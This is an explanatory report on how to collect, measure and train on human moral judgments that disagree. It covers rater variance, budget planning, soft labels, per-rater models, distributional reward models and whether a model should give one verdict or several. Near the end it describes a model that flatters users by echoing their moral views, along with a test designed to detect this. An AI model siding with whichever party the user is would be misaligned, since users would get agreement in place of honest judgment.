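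In a collection of social media comments that raters had judged in batches of 20, keeping the batches intact raised the number of ratings needed for the accuracy measure from 500 to 2,500, and for other measures by a factor of two to five. The cause is variance between raters. A strict rater is strict about every item, so averaging 20 ratings from one person removes much less error than averaging 20 ratings from 20 people.

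The best number of raters per item also depended on what the team measured. The table gives that number, followed by the total ratings needed.

| Measure | DICES-350, raters tracked | Social media comments, batches intact |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy against the majority label | 40 (5,000) | 1 (2,500) |
| Average gap between the model's and people's shares of each answer | 100 (1,000) | 20 (1,000) |
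| How often Model A's shares are closer than Model B's | 100 (1,000) | 4 (2,500) |

The team tried at most 100 raters per item, so the best number for DICES-350 could be higher. The accuracy figures are uncertain. In *Forest vs Tree*, Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025) had found one rater per item best for accuracy, using distributions fitted to the same DICES ratings. In that simulation, each artificial model also gives as many answers per item as there are raters. A majority vote over many answers cancels Model B's random errors, so Model B catches up with Model A. A real model that makes the same mistake every time wouldn't catch up, and extra raters might then look more useful.

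Korn and Welty (2026) conclude in *Building better AI benchmarks* that matching a majority vote calls for more items, while capturing the range of opinion calls for more raters, often over ten per item.

The results of an earlier Google study seem to conflict with this. For *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (Riley, Deutsch and colleagues, 2024), professional translators marked errors in machine translations of 181 documents, with three translators per document. The team then simulated smaller studies by sampling from these ratings. Simulated studies with one rating per translation gave more stable rankings of the translation systems than those with two ratings per translation and half as many documents.

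The two teams were estimating different quantities. Riley and colleagues wanted an average, namely how much better one system is than another across all documents. With N items and K ratings per item, the error in an average gap is roughly:

error variance = σ²(gap across items)/N + σ²(rating noise)/(N × K)

A fixed budget sets N × K, so the second term stays the same however the builder divides the ratings. Only more items can reduce the first term, so one rating per item is best. This assumes independent errors, so the ratings should still come from many people.

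To measure the range of opinion, we need to know how people divide on each item. Suppose 60% of a population would call closing the elevator doors wrong. One model correctly predicts 60%, and another predicts 100%. With one rater, the observed share is either 0% or 100%. The correct model is off by 40 points six times in ten and by 60 points the rest of the time, for an average error of 48 points. The overconfident model matches the observed share six times in ten and is off by 100 points the rest of the time, for an average error of 40 points.

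The worse model scores better, and adding similar items would only make this wrong result look more certain. With 20 raters, the correct model's average miss falls to about 9 points, while the other's stays at 40. Squaring the misses before averaging would also rank the models correctly, because the noise from having one rater would then add the same amount to both scores. A builder with a tight budget should therefore choose the measure before paying for more raters.

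Riley and colleagues warn that the choice depends on whether raters or items add more noise, and that they studied rankings, not absolute quality. Another of their findings probably transfers more easily to moral data. Having the same person rate every system's version of a document roughly doubled the stability of the English–German rankings compared with assigning translations freely. When people judge several models' moral verdicts, each rater should likewise see all the models' answers to a scenario.

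*Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (Kohli, 2026) tested how many annotators per item are needed to train a model on the range of opinion. Kohli took a language inference dataset with 100 judgments per item and trained models on smaller samples of those judgments. About ten annotators per item gave most of the available improvement in matching the share of annotators who chose each label. Learning which items people disagree about took 20 to 50. Kohli kept the number of items constant, so the results don't show whether the money for extra annotators would have been better spent on new items.

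### The model's own prompts, runs and versions

A model's verdicts have facets too, and repeated runs are often the least useful to add. In Kishore's simulated data, running one prompt on one model five times raises the coefficient only from 0.74 to 0.78. Four calls that combine two prompts with two models raise it to 0.88, and four prompts with three models, run once each, raise it to 0.93.

Messing found much the same with real verdicts from language models that judged the safety of other models' answers. Using three judges and three prompts instead of one of each cut the projected standard error by 49%, at nine times the cost. Using three judges and five prompts, and running each combination eight times, cut the error by only a further 5%, at 120 times the cost of one judge and one prompt.

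Repeated runs can matter more when comparing two models on the same questions. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) separates variation between a model's answers to one question from variation between questions. Comparing the models question by question removes much of the variation between questions, since similar models tend to do badly on the same ones. Most of what remains is typically variation between runs. On a coding test with 164 questions, pairing the questions and averaging over runs lowers the smallest detectable difference from about 11 points to between 2 and 4. Wang mostly studied coding and mathematics, where one sampled solution may work and the next fail, and didn't estimate the effect of prompts separately. A pilot can show whether variation between runs matters as much for moral verdicts.

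The model can be treated as fixed or random. It is fixed if the claim concerns one named version. A claim about a product over several years also covers later versions, and a study of one version can't be used to estimate how much they'll differ. Kishore recommends recording version identifiers and access dates, since companies update models without notice. Treating Kishore's three models as the only ones of interest raises the coefficient from 0.93 to 0.98, but the result then applies only to those three models.

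The reliability of a panel that mixes human and AI raters can depend on the mix as well as the number of raters. In the study of Chinese essays, *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory*, one human and two AI raters were more reliable than three AI raters. But for email replies, adding a second AI rater to a panel of one human and one AI lowered reliability. All raters had equal weight, so the two AI raters, which were less consistent than the human, made up two-thirds of the score.

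High reliability can also hide a shared bias. Kishore built a preference for longer answers into the simulated models' scores, and this bias increased the apparent signal. The models' average scores still correlated with people's at 0.88. The bias showed up only in a direct test of whether answer length predicted the gap between the models' scores and people's.

### One interval for the model and the raters

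Suppose 25 people judge all 500 items in a test, and two models answer each item under the same three prompts. Model A matches individual raters 4 percentage points more often than Model B. That gap varies from item to item, from prompt to prompt and from rater to rater, and all three contribute to its uncertainty:

variance of the gap = (variance across items)/500 + (variance across prompts)/3 + (variance across raters)/25

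With invented standard deviations of 35 points across items, 2 across prompts and 6 across raters, the squared standard error is 2.45 + 1.33 + 1.44 = 5.22, so the standard error is 2.3 points. The formula has no separate terms for random differences between runs or raters' occasional slips because the variation across items already includes most of both.

| Sources of uncertainty included | 95% interval with 500 items | 95% interval with 5,000 items |
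|---|---|---|
| Items only | 0.9 to 7.1 | 3.0 to 5.0 |
| Items, prompts and raters | −0.5 to 8.5 | 0.6 to 7.4 |

The items-only interval becomes more misleading as the test grows, because adding items doesn't reduce the uncertainty from prompts and raters. Messing showed this with language models' ratings of paired chatbot answers. Intervals based on one judge and one prompt should have contained the average across all three judges and five prompts 95% of the time, but with 2,000 comparisons they did so only 78% of the time.

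For measures that aren't simple averages, such as accuracy against a majority label, an analyst can resample the data instead. In *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024) repeatedly draw new sets of items and, within each item, new human and model responses. For a moral dataset, the analyst should draw whole raters, as Pandita and colleagues do, along with the items, prompts and runs, and recompute the gap each time. The middle 95% of the results gives the interval, which tends to be slightly too wide when everything is resampled together. But three prompts are too few for any method, so the intervals in the table are probably too narrow.

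### Planning the budget

A builder should start with a small crossed pilot that varies everything the final claim will cover. The core described earlier, with 30 raters and 40 scenarios, is about the right kind, but it has only two countries. A builder who wants to make a worldwide claim should divide the same raters among more countries. Every prompt in the model's part of the pilot has to ask for the same kind of answer. Messing had to exclude one that didn't tell models to answer with a letter. Counting the resulting cut-off answers as wrong would have raised the prompts' share of the error variance from under 3% to 70%.

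The next step is to estimate the components and their uncertainty. Hardy and Kim calculate their coefficients from many plausible sets of components instead of one best estimate, which gives an interval for each coefficient. These intervals can help identify designs that are risky because they look good only under the best estimate.

The forecast compares designs the builder can afford. Suppose the budget covers 12,000 judgments and the dataset will have 1,000 scenarios, with different raters for each. Differences in raters' strictness then count as relative error.

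| Ratings per scenario | Countries | Wordings | Coefficient | If both item interactions are twice as large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1 | 1 | 0.73 | 0.61 |
| 12 | 4 | 3 | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| 60 | 4 | 3 | 0.91 | 0.85 |

The "item interactions" here are country-by-item and item-by-wording. The second design is better than the first under either assumption, and the third costs five times as much for a modest gain. Adding three countries also means paying for recruitment and translation. If that costs as much as 6,000 judgments, the builder could instead collect 18 ratings per scenario in one country with three wordings, for a coefficient of 0.81. That may be a sensible compromise, as long as nobody describes the labels as representing moral judgment worldwide.

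Messing tested this kind of forecast on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for language models with a known answer key. After a pilot of 30 questions, the best plan according to the forecast was to add questions until the pool of 200 ran out, and then add prompts. At larger budgets, this plan produced about half the error of only adding questions. Moral datasets have no answer key, but a builder can hold back some of the items that have many ratings each and check whether the forecast predicts how closely two separate panels agree on those items.

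The builder should then collect judgments in batches, with random assignment and persistent rater identifiers. After the first batch, the builder re-estimates the components and updates the forecast. If lasting disagreement between raters turns out larger than the pilot suggested, the remaining money should go to more raters per scenario. If the item-by-wording component is larger, the money should go to more wordings. The builder should decide in advance how precise the results need to be and stop collecting once they reach that precision. Testing after every batch whether one model is significantly better, and stopping as soon as it is, would produce too many false positives.

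## Choosing training targets from the variance components

The variance components help a developer decide how to turn the collected ratings into training targets, the answers that training pushes a model toward. If 60% of people would call closing the elevator doors wrong, the target could be "wrong", "60% wrong", or a separate verdict for each rater or each country.

| Largest source of variance | Training target | Main risk |
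|---|---|---|
| Items | One label per item | The model becomes as certain about contested acts as about obvious ones |
| Occasion noise | Averages of repeated ratings, or shares corrected for slips | Honest hesitation gets treated as error |
| Rater-by-item interaction | Soft labels, or a prediction for each rater | Soft labels hide who disagrees; rater-specific predictions need many judgments per person |
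| Country-by-item interaction | A separate target for each group | The model stereotypes people by group |
| Item-by-wording interaction | Averages over paraphrases, or consistency training | The model learns to ignore changes that matter |

Most datasets need more than one row of the table. In the running example, the item component is 0.40, occasion noise is 0.22 and the rater-by-item interaction is 0.17. A single label is enough for acts far from the cutoff, but acts near it need repeated ratings and soft labels. Obvious acts inflate the item component, so the developer should also examine the contested acts separately. The purpose of the labels still takes priority over the variance components, so a company enforcing its own policy needs one label per item regardless of how large each component is.

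### One label or a share

Majority voting gives the model one label to learn for each item. The model outputs a probability q that the act is wrong. If the label is "wrong", the loss (the penalty that training reduces) is −log q, which keeps falling as q approaches 1. Training therefore pushes the model toward certainty about the elevator doors as well as the stolen wallet.

Majority labels can also contradict each other. *Dealing with Disagreements* (Mostafazadeh Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran, 2021) describes two sentences that contain the same phrase but are labeled by different panels. If most of one panel finds the phrase offensive and most of the other doesn't, the model receives opposite labels for similar content.

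A soft label keeps the share p of raters who voted "wrong". The cross-entropy loss then counts both answers in proportion to their votes:

loss = −p log q − (1 − p) log(1 − q)

With p = 0.6, the loss is 0.67 if the model outputs 60% and 1.85 if it outputs 99%. The loss is lowest when the model's output, q, equals p. When training software accepts only one label per example, the developer can draw a new label from the votes on each pass through the data. The objective is the same on average, as *Same Target, Different Basins* (2026) explains.

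*Distributions In, Distributions Out* (Singh, Tiwari and colleagues, 2025) compared training on soft labels with training on majority labels for language inference, politeness and ambiguous photographs. Soft labels raised accuracy by 3.6 percentage points on language inference and made no significant difference to accuracy on the other two. On all three, they brought the share the model gave each answer closer to the share of people who chose it. The paper reports an average improvement of 32% in KL divergence, which measures the gap between the two sets of shares, but its results for the three datasets work out at 13%, 16% and 32%.

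The benefit of soft labels depends on how ambiguous the items are. In *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration* (2026), they added 4 to 7 points of accuracy on an ambiguous image dataset, and less on clear images. More complex methods may not be worth using. *Instance-Level Costs for Nuanced Classifier Evaluation* (2026) describes an earlier comparison in which soft labels, or training on every individual judgment, did better than more complex approaches. It adds that such comparisons measure how well a model matches the spread of opinion, not how good its decisions are.

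*Scruples* (2020), a dataset of verdicts on real-life anecdotes, came with models trained on every annotation. They predicted a range for the share of people who would give each verdict, rather than a single figure, so a developer could distinguish acts that people disagreed about from acts for which the model's prediction was uncertain.

### Why raw shares overstate disagreement

Singh and colleagues argue that when annotators legitimately disagree, the correct target is the distribution of their answers rather than a noisy estimate of it. But that distribution includes some answers that the same people would not give again. For one pair of patients in the repeated kidney choices, 37% of choices went to the less popular patient, and participants departed from their own usual choice about 14% of the time.

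Suppose that everyone has a settled view and gives the opposite answer 14% of the time. Out of 100 people, 32 favor the less popular patient and 68 favor the other. About 4 or 5 of the 32 slip, and so do 9 or 10 of the 68. The less popular patient gains about five votes overall and ends up with 37. To recover the settled share from the observed one, we reverse this calculation:

settled share = (observed share − slip rate) / (1 − 2 × slip rate) = (0.37 − 0.14) / (1 − 0.28) ≈ 0.32

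The formula assumes that both sides slip equally often. If people in the majority slip 10% of the time and people in the minority 20%, the settled minority is 39%, so the raw share understates it. If those rates are reversed, the settled minority is 24%. Slip rates could differ if people on one side are closer to indifference, or if careless raters tend to click the first option. With at least three answers per person, an analyst can estimate a slip rate for each side.

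The same slip rate also can't be used for every item. On the easy kidney pairs, people departed from their usual choice about 1% of the time. If 10% of raters dissent on an easy item, correcting for a 14% slip rate makes the estimated minority share negative and erases what may be a real minority, while correcting for a 1% rate gives an estimate of 9%.

A changed answer is not always a slip, since people who are torn have no settled view to recover. Singh and colleagues are right that the raw share is the best target for a model that predicts how a random person would answer today. The corrected share is better for claims about how many people hold each view.

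### One model with an output for each rater

A soft label records that 40% of raters dissented, but not whether the same people dissent on similar acts. Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues preserve this information with a shared model that has a separate output for each rater:

1. A language model converts the text into a list of numbers that all the outputs share.
2. Each rater's output converts those numbers into a predicted verdict for that rater.
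3. The loss for an item adds up the errors only for raters who judged it.
4. Training adjusts the shared part using everyone's judgments and each output using one person's.

The developer can use the model's prediction for one rater, the majority of its predictions across raters, or the share of raters predicted to answer "wrong". On seven yes-or-no tasks involving hate speech and emotion, this design predicted the majority label at least as well as a model trained on majority labels. Disagreement among its predictions also tracked disagreement among raters better than standard measures of model uncertainty did.

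Ren, Mitchell and Roughan (*Learning Moral Diversity*, 2026) applied a similar design to 35,108 tweets that 23 trained annotators had labeled for the moral values they express. The F1 score, which penalizes both missed and false detections, was 62.6 out of 100 when the model had no information about the annotator. It rose to 66.8 when the model gave each annotator a fixed leaning toward each answer, and to 72.8 when it gave each a full output layer. A fixed leaning resembles strictness because it doesn't depend on the tweet. A full layer can also capture the rater-by-item interaction, and the step from fixed leanings to full layers produced more than half of the total gain. However, some groups of annotators had few or no tweets in common, so part of an annotator's apparent outlook may reflect which tweets they received. The annotators also labeled more than 5,000 tweets each on average,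 far more than most crowdworkers would.

*LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) reports on a contest to predict disagreement about sarcasm, irony, paraphrases and language inference. The three best teams predicted each rater's answers first, then used those predictions to calculate the share of raters giving each answer. The winning team gave its model examples of each rater's past answers, which helped a great deal. Age, gender and other background details added almost nothing, though another team found nationality and ethnicity useful. On the irony data, which had 506 raters, only the winner predicted individuals significantly better than a rule that always gave the most common answer, with an error rate of 29% against 32%. Every rater in the test had also appeared in training, so the contest did not test predictions for new raters.

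### Targets for groups

*NUTMEG*, the method for separating spam from group disagreement, can supply a target for each country or other group. It assumes that labels arise in three steps:

1. Each group has one true label for each item.
2. Each annotator either tries or doesn't on a given item, with a probability that varies from person to person.
3. Annotators who try give their group's label. The others answer according to habit, such as mostly clicking "not wrong".

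The software infers the most plausible group labels and spam rates from the recorded labels. For example, suppose annotators try 80% of the time and otherwise toss a coin, so each gives the group's label 90% of the time. If "wrong" and "not wrong" start out equally likely, one vote for "wrong" makes it 90% likely to be the group's label. Two votes for "wrong" make it 99% likely, and a split vote leaves it at 50%.

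Recovering a small group's labels takes many annotations per item. In *NUTMEG*'s simulations, five annotations per item were enough to recover 92% of a minority's labels when the minority made up 30% of the annotators. When it made up 10%, 15 annotations per item recovered a smaller share. On real data, training on the estimated group labels improved predictions of politeness but not of offensiveness.

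Assuming one label per group is a serious limitation for moral data because it treats sincere dissent within a group as spam. In the running example, lasting disagreement about particular acts is more than three times as large within countries (0.17) as between them (0.05). *NUTMEG* is better suited to data in which disagreement between groups is larger than disagreement within them.

Belay, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Majority Voting*, group annotators using only their labels. They calculate Cohen's kappa for each pair of annotators on the items both have labeled, then subtract it from 1 to get a distance. The k-means algorithm sorts the annotators into a fixed number of clusters, usually three, so that members of each cluster are close together. Each cluster's majority vote on an item becomes its label for that item, and a shared model learns one output per cluster.

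Belay and colleagues could compare clusters of annotators with individual annotators on 15 datasets of sentiment, emotion and hate speech. With a shared model, clusters scored higher on 11 of them. One reason is that some annotators provide too few labels to learn from. In the Nigerian Pidgin data, one annotator labeled 46% of the posts and another only 4%. But every method was scored against the overall majority label, so the results show that clusters help predict the majority label but don't show whether they preserve minority views.

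### Shrinking sparse estimates

When a person or group has few ratings, the developer can move the estimate toward the average of a larger group. The variance components determine how far:

estimate = group mean + weight × (own mean − group mean)

weight = lasting variance / (lasting variance + noise variance / number of ratings)

Suppose Rater 3 gives the elevator scene a 9 and the average in Rater 3's country is 6. In the running example, the lasting variance among people in one country who read the same wording is 0.24, mostly from the rater-by-item interaction and strictness, and the noise variance is 0.22. With one rating, the weight on Rater 3's own score is 0.24/0.46, or 0.52, and the estimate of Rater 3's settled verdict is 7.6. With four ratings averaging 9, the weight would be 0.81 and the estimate 8.4.

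The same formula works for groups. If four raters from one country score an act two points above the worldwide average, the best estimate for that country is only about 0.8 points above it. Penalties can have a similar effect in neural networks. Ren and colleagues penalize large annotator-specific values and keep the average annotator leaning at zero, so annotators with few labels stay closer to the average.

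Shrinking makes estimates more accurate on average, but it makes unusual people look more ordinary than they are. If a particular dissenter's view matters, asking that person again is better than relying on the formula.

### Training across wordings

If the item-by-wording component is large, the developer can collect ratings on several paraphrases of each item and use their average rating as the training label for every paraphrase.

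Consistency training needs fewer human ratings. The model judges two paraphrases of the same scene, and the loss penalizes the difference between its answers. A model could avoid this penalty by giving every act the same verdict, so the developer still needs human labels. If a faulty paraphrase changed a morally important fact, such as whether the victim is a person or an insect, the penalty would train the model to ignore that fact. People should check the paraphrases, and the training data should include small edits that do change the verdict.

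The disagreement contest provides limited evidence, and it didn't measure whether answers became steadier across wordings. Leonardelli and colleagues report that one team's paraphrases and back-translations (translating a text into another language and back) helped on the two smallest datasets. Another team combined several kinds of rewording and tied for first in predicting shares on the irony data.

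### Disagreement inside reward models

Chatbot developers often train on comparisons instead of verdicts. Raters see two responses and pick the better one. A reward model learns from those choices to score responses, and further training pushes the chatbot toward responses with high scores. The standard version, the Bradley–Terry model, links scores to choices like this:

share preferring A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

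If 68% of raters prefer response A, its score is 0.75 higher than the other response's, whether everyone finds the two nearly equal or two camps firmly disagree. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) points out that disagreement can only appear in this model as a smaller gap between scores. A chatbot trained to maximize the score can then give the majority's preferred response nearly 100% of the time, even though only 68% of raters prefer it.

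*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that a reward model trained on pooled comparisons ranks responses by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by how often it beats the others. In the paper's example, an assistant for college applicants can mention the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students in the United States. Suppose that 80% of users have high incomes and lose 1 point each because the information is a slight nuisance, while the others gain 10 points each. Mentioning the grant brings an average benefit of 1.2 points but loses 80% of comparisons, so the reward model scores it lower.

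Comparisons record which response people prefer but not how strongly. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always use comparisons alone to rank responses correctly by average benefit. They acknowledge that counting the strength of preferences is also risky, because it gives the most weight to people with extreme preferences.

Their alternative gives each response a distribution of scores. They tested it on data that combined two sets of comparisons, one judged for helpfulness and the other for harmlessness, without telling the model which was which. They calculated the share of score variance that the responses explained, which is similar to the item component's share. It was 0.89 for the helpfulness data, 0.77 for the harmlessness data and 0.53 for the two combined. The lower combined figure shows that the method detected the hidden conflict.

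The distribution also has to affect which response ranks highest. When ranking responses to manipulative prompts by average score, one version preferred the harmful response 32% of the time, compared with 25% for a standard reward model. Ranking by the bottom 1% of each distribution lowered the rate to 13%. For moral questions, a similar rule would favor answers that almost nobody strongly rejects, but those answers might say very little.

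Comparisons alone don't determine the scale of these distributions. If a developer doubles every average score and every standard deviation, the predicted choices stay the same. Fang and colleagues solve this by also recording whether each response passes a low and a high threshold. For example, if 84% of raters score a response above 4 and 50% score it above 6, a bell curve with a mean of 6 and a standard deviation of 2 fits both percentages. Fang and colleagues used other models to produce these threshold labels in their experiments, but a moral dataset with human ratings from 0 to 10 already contains the same information.

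A bell curve has only one peak, so it can't represent two opposed camps. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) uses a more flexible distribution, which more often had several peaks when human raters disagreed more. In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) train several reward models and weight them to match how people's preferences split. If 68% of people prefer response A to response B, models with 68% of the total weight should score A higher. This method doesn't require knowing which rater gave which judgment, but infinitely many mixtures of models fit the same percentages, so the individual models don't necessarily correspond to real groups of people.

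Without repeated comparisons by the same people, all these methods reproduce raters' slips along with their firm disagreements.

### Fine-tuning on kidney decisions

In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) tested what a model can learn from a fairly small set of human choices. In their main data, 132 people each made 40 choices between two patients who differed in age, drinking habits and number of dependents. The team trained four small, now dated open models on each person's first 30 choices (3,960 in total) and tested them on the last ten.

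| Answers allowed | Accuracy before training | Accuracy after training | Simple models trained only on these choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient A or B | 54–58% | 69–77% | 77–78% |
| Patient A, B or a coin flip | 41–46% | 56–66% | 64–67% |

Training clearly improved agreement. The team attributes the remaining errors to preferences too subtle for the models to learn, but the scores may also be close to the highest possible with these prompts. The prompts described the patients but not the person choosing, so a model could do no better than predict the most common choice for each pair. The best language model and the simple models all reached about the same accuracy, as they would if they were at that limit.

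None of the models chose the coin flip before training. Afterward they chose it fairly often, but more than 60% of their coin flips came on decisions where the person had picked a patient, and they missed more than 75% of the decisions where the person had chosen the coin flip. Dickerson and colleagues conclude that the models learned to express indecision without learning when it was appropriate.

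Those percentages are weaker evidence than they seem. Suppose people flip the coin on a quarter of their decisions, unpredictably. A model that also flips a quarter of the time would be wrong on 75% of its flips, even though its overall rate is right. A better test would compare, for each pair, the share of people who flip with the model's probability of flipping. The team suggests training future models to match the distribution of human choices instead of single answers.

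### Which verdict should a model give?

Predicting everyone's verdict perfectly doesn't settle what a model should tell someone who asks whether closing the elevator doors was wrong. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) distinguishes three ways to respect disagreement: matching a population's spread of answers, presenting all the reasonable answers, or adopting a chosen perspective. A developer can also have the model give one defensible answer. A model with an output for each rater can support any of these policies, so the developer doesn't have to choose one before training.

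Matching the spread of people's judgments suits a system that simulates surveys or forecasts public reactions, but it makes little sense for one that gives advice. If 60% of people think an act was wrong, about 60 of every 100 users would hear that it was wrong and the rest that it was fine, purely by chance. Halpern and colleagues recommend this kind of sampling mainly for creative work, where variety is valuable in itself.

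A system that has to act must settle on one answer, as when only one patient can receive a kidney. The main objection to giving a single answer is that the majority always wins. Soft labels don't prevent this, since a model that has learned a 60/40 split but reports only the likelier verdict will always side with the 60%. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) makes the broader point that training designed for diversity can still end in a single selected target. Dickerson and colleagues add that a single confident answer looks authoritative and makes reasonable disagreement harder to see.

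A defender of majority rule can reply that it counts everyone equally and that any other rule lets a smaller group decide. This is a good reply when both sides have about the same amount at stake, but it is weaker in cases like the Pell Grant, where majority rule lets a small convenience for most people outweigh a large benefit to a few. In those cases, the developer can ask raters how much each outcome matters to them, report the split alongside the verdict, and give people a way to appeal.

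A system can present several views instead of choosing one. *Value Kaleidoscope* (Sorensen, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) describes a system that lists the values, rights and duties for and against an act. For a lie told to protect a friend's feelings, it might list the friend's well-being in favor and honesty against. GPT-4 generated the training lists, and three reviewers unanimously approved 91% of a sample. Reviewers suggested missing considerations only 0.35% of the time, but this is weak evidence that the lists are complete, because people often fail to notice what a plausible list leaves out.

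The developer also has to decide which views are reasonable enough to include, and listing them can make a fringe view look as respectable as a common one. Asking the same people again can help. If nearly all the dissent on an act disappears, there may be no second view to present. If the dissent is stable, the system can describe it and say roughly how many people share it. This seems the best default for everyday moral advice, though the developer must still judge whether a stable view is defensible.

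Adapting to the user is appealing. *Unifying Data Perspectivism and Personalization* (2022) argues that on subjective questions, predicting the labels of annotators you know little about isn't very useful. When developers know little about a user, they may be tempted to infer the user's views from nationality, age or religion, which risks stereotyping. Most of the variation in the running example lies within countries, and Halpern and colleagues note that even people who match on every recorded trait can disagree sharply.

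Group targets are defensible when a system serves a whole country or has to follow local norms, because a rough guess is better than assuming that everyone shares the largest group's view. For an individual, the developer should start from the broader average and use the shrinkage formula to update it with that person's judgments. This may take more than a handful of examples. Dickerson and colleagues found that a few examples in the prompt didn't recover individual preferences about kidney allocation. In the disagreement contest, however, past answers helped considerably.

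Flattery is harder to avoid, because a model that has learned a user's moral views can repeat them back. Halpern and colleagues warn that personalization can create echo chambers, and prefer a small set of viewpoints to one model per user. Defenders of personalization can answer that applying someone's values differs from telling them what they want to hear. A developer can test for flattery by giving a system the same facts twice, once with the user as the person who closed the elevator doors and once with the same user as the person left outside. A system that applies the user's values should give the same verdict on closing the doors both times, rather than siding with the user in each version.
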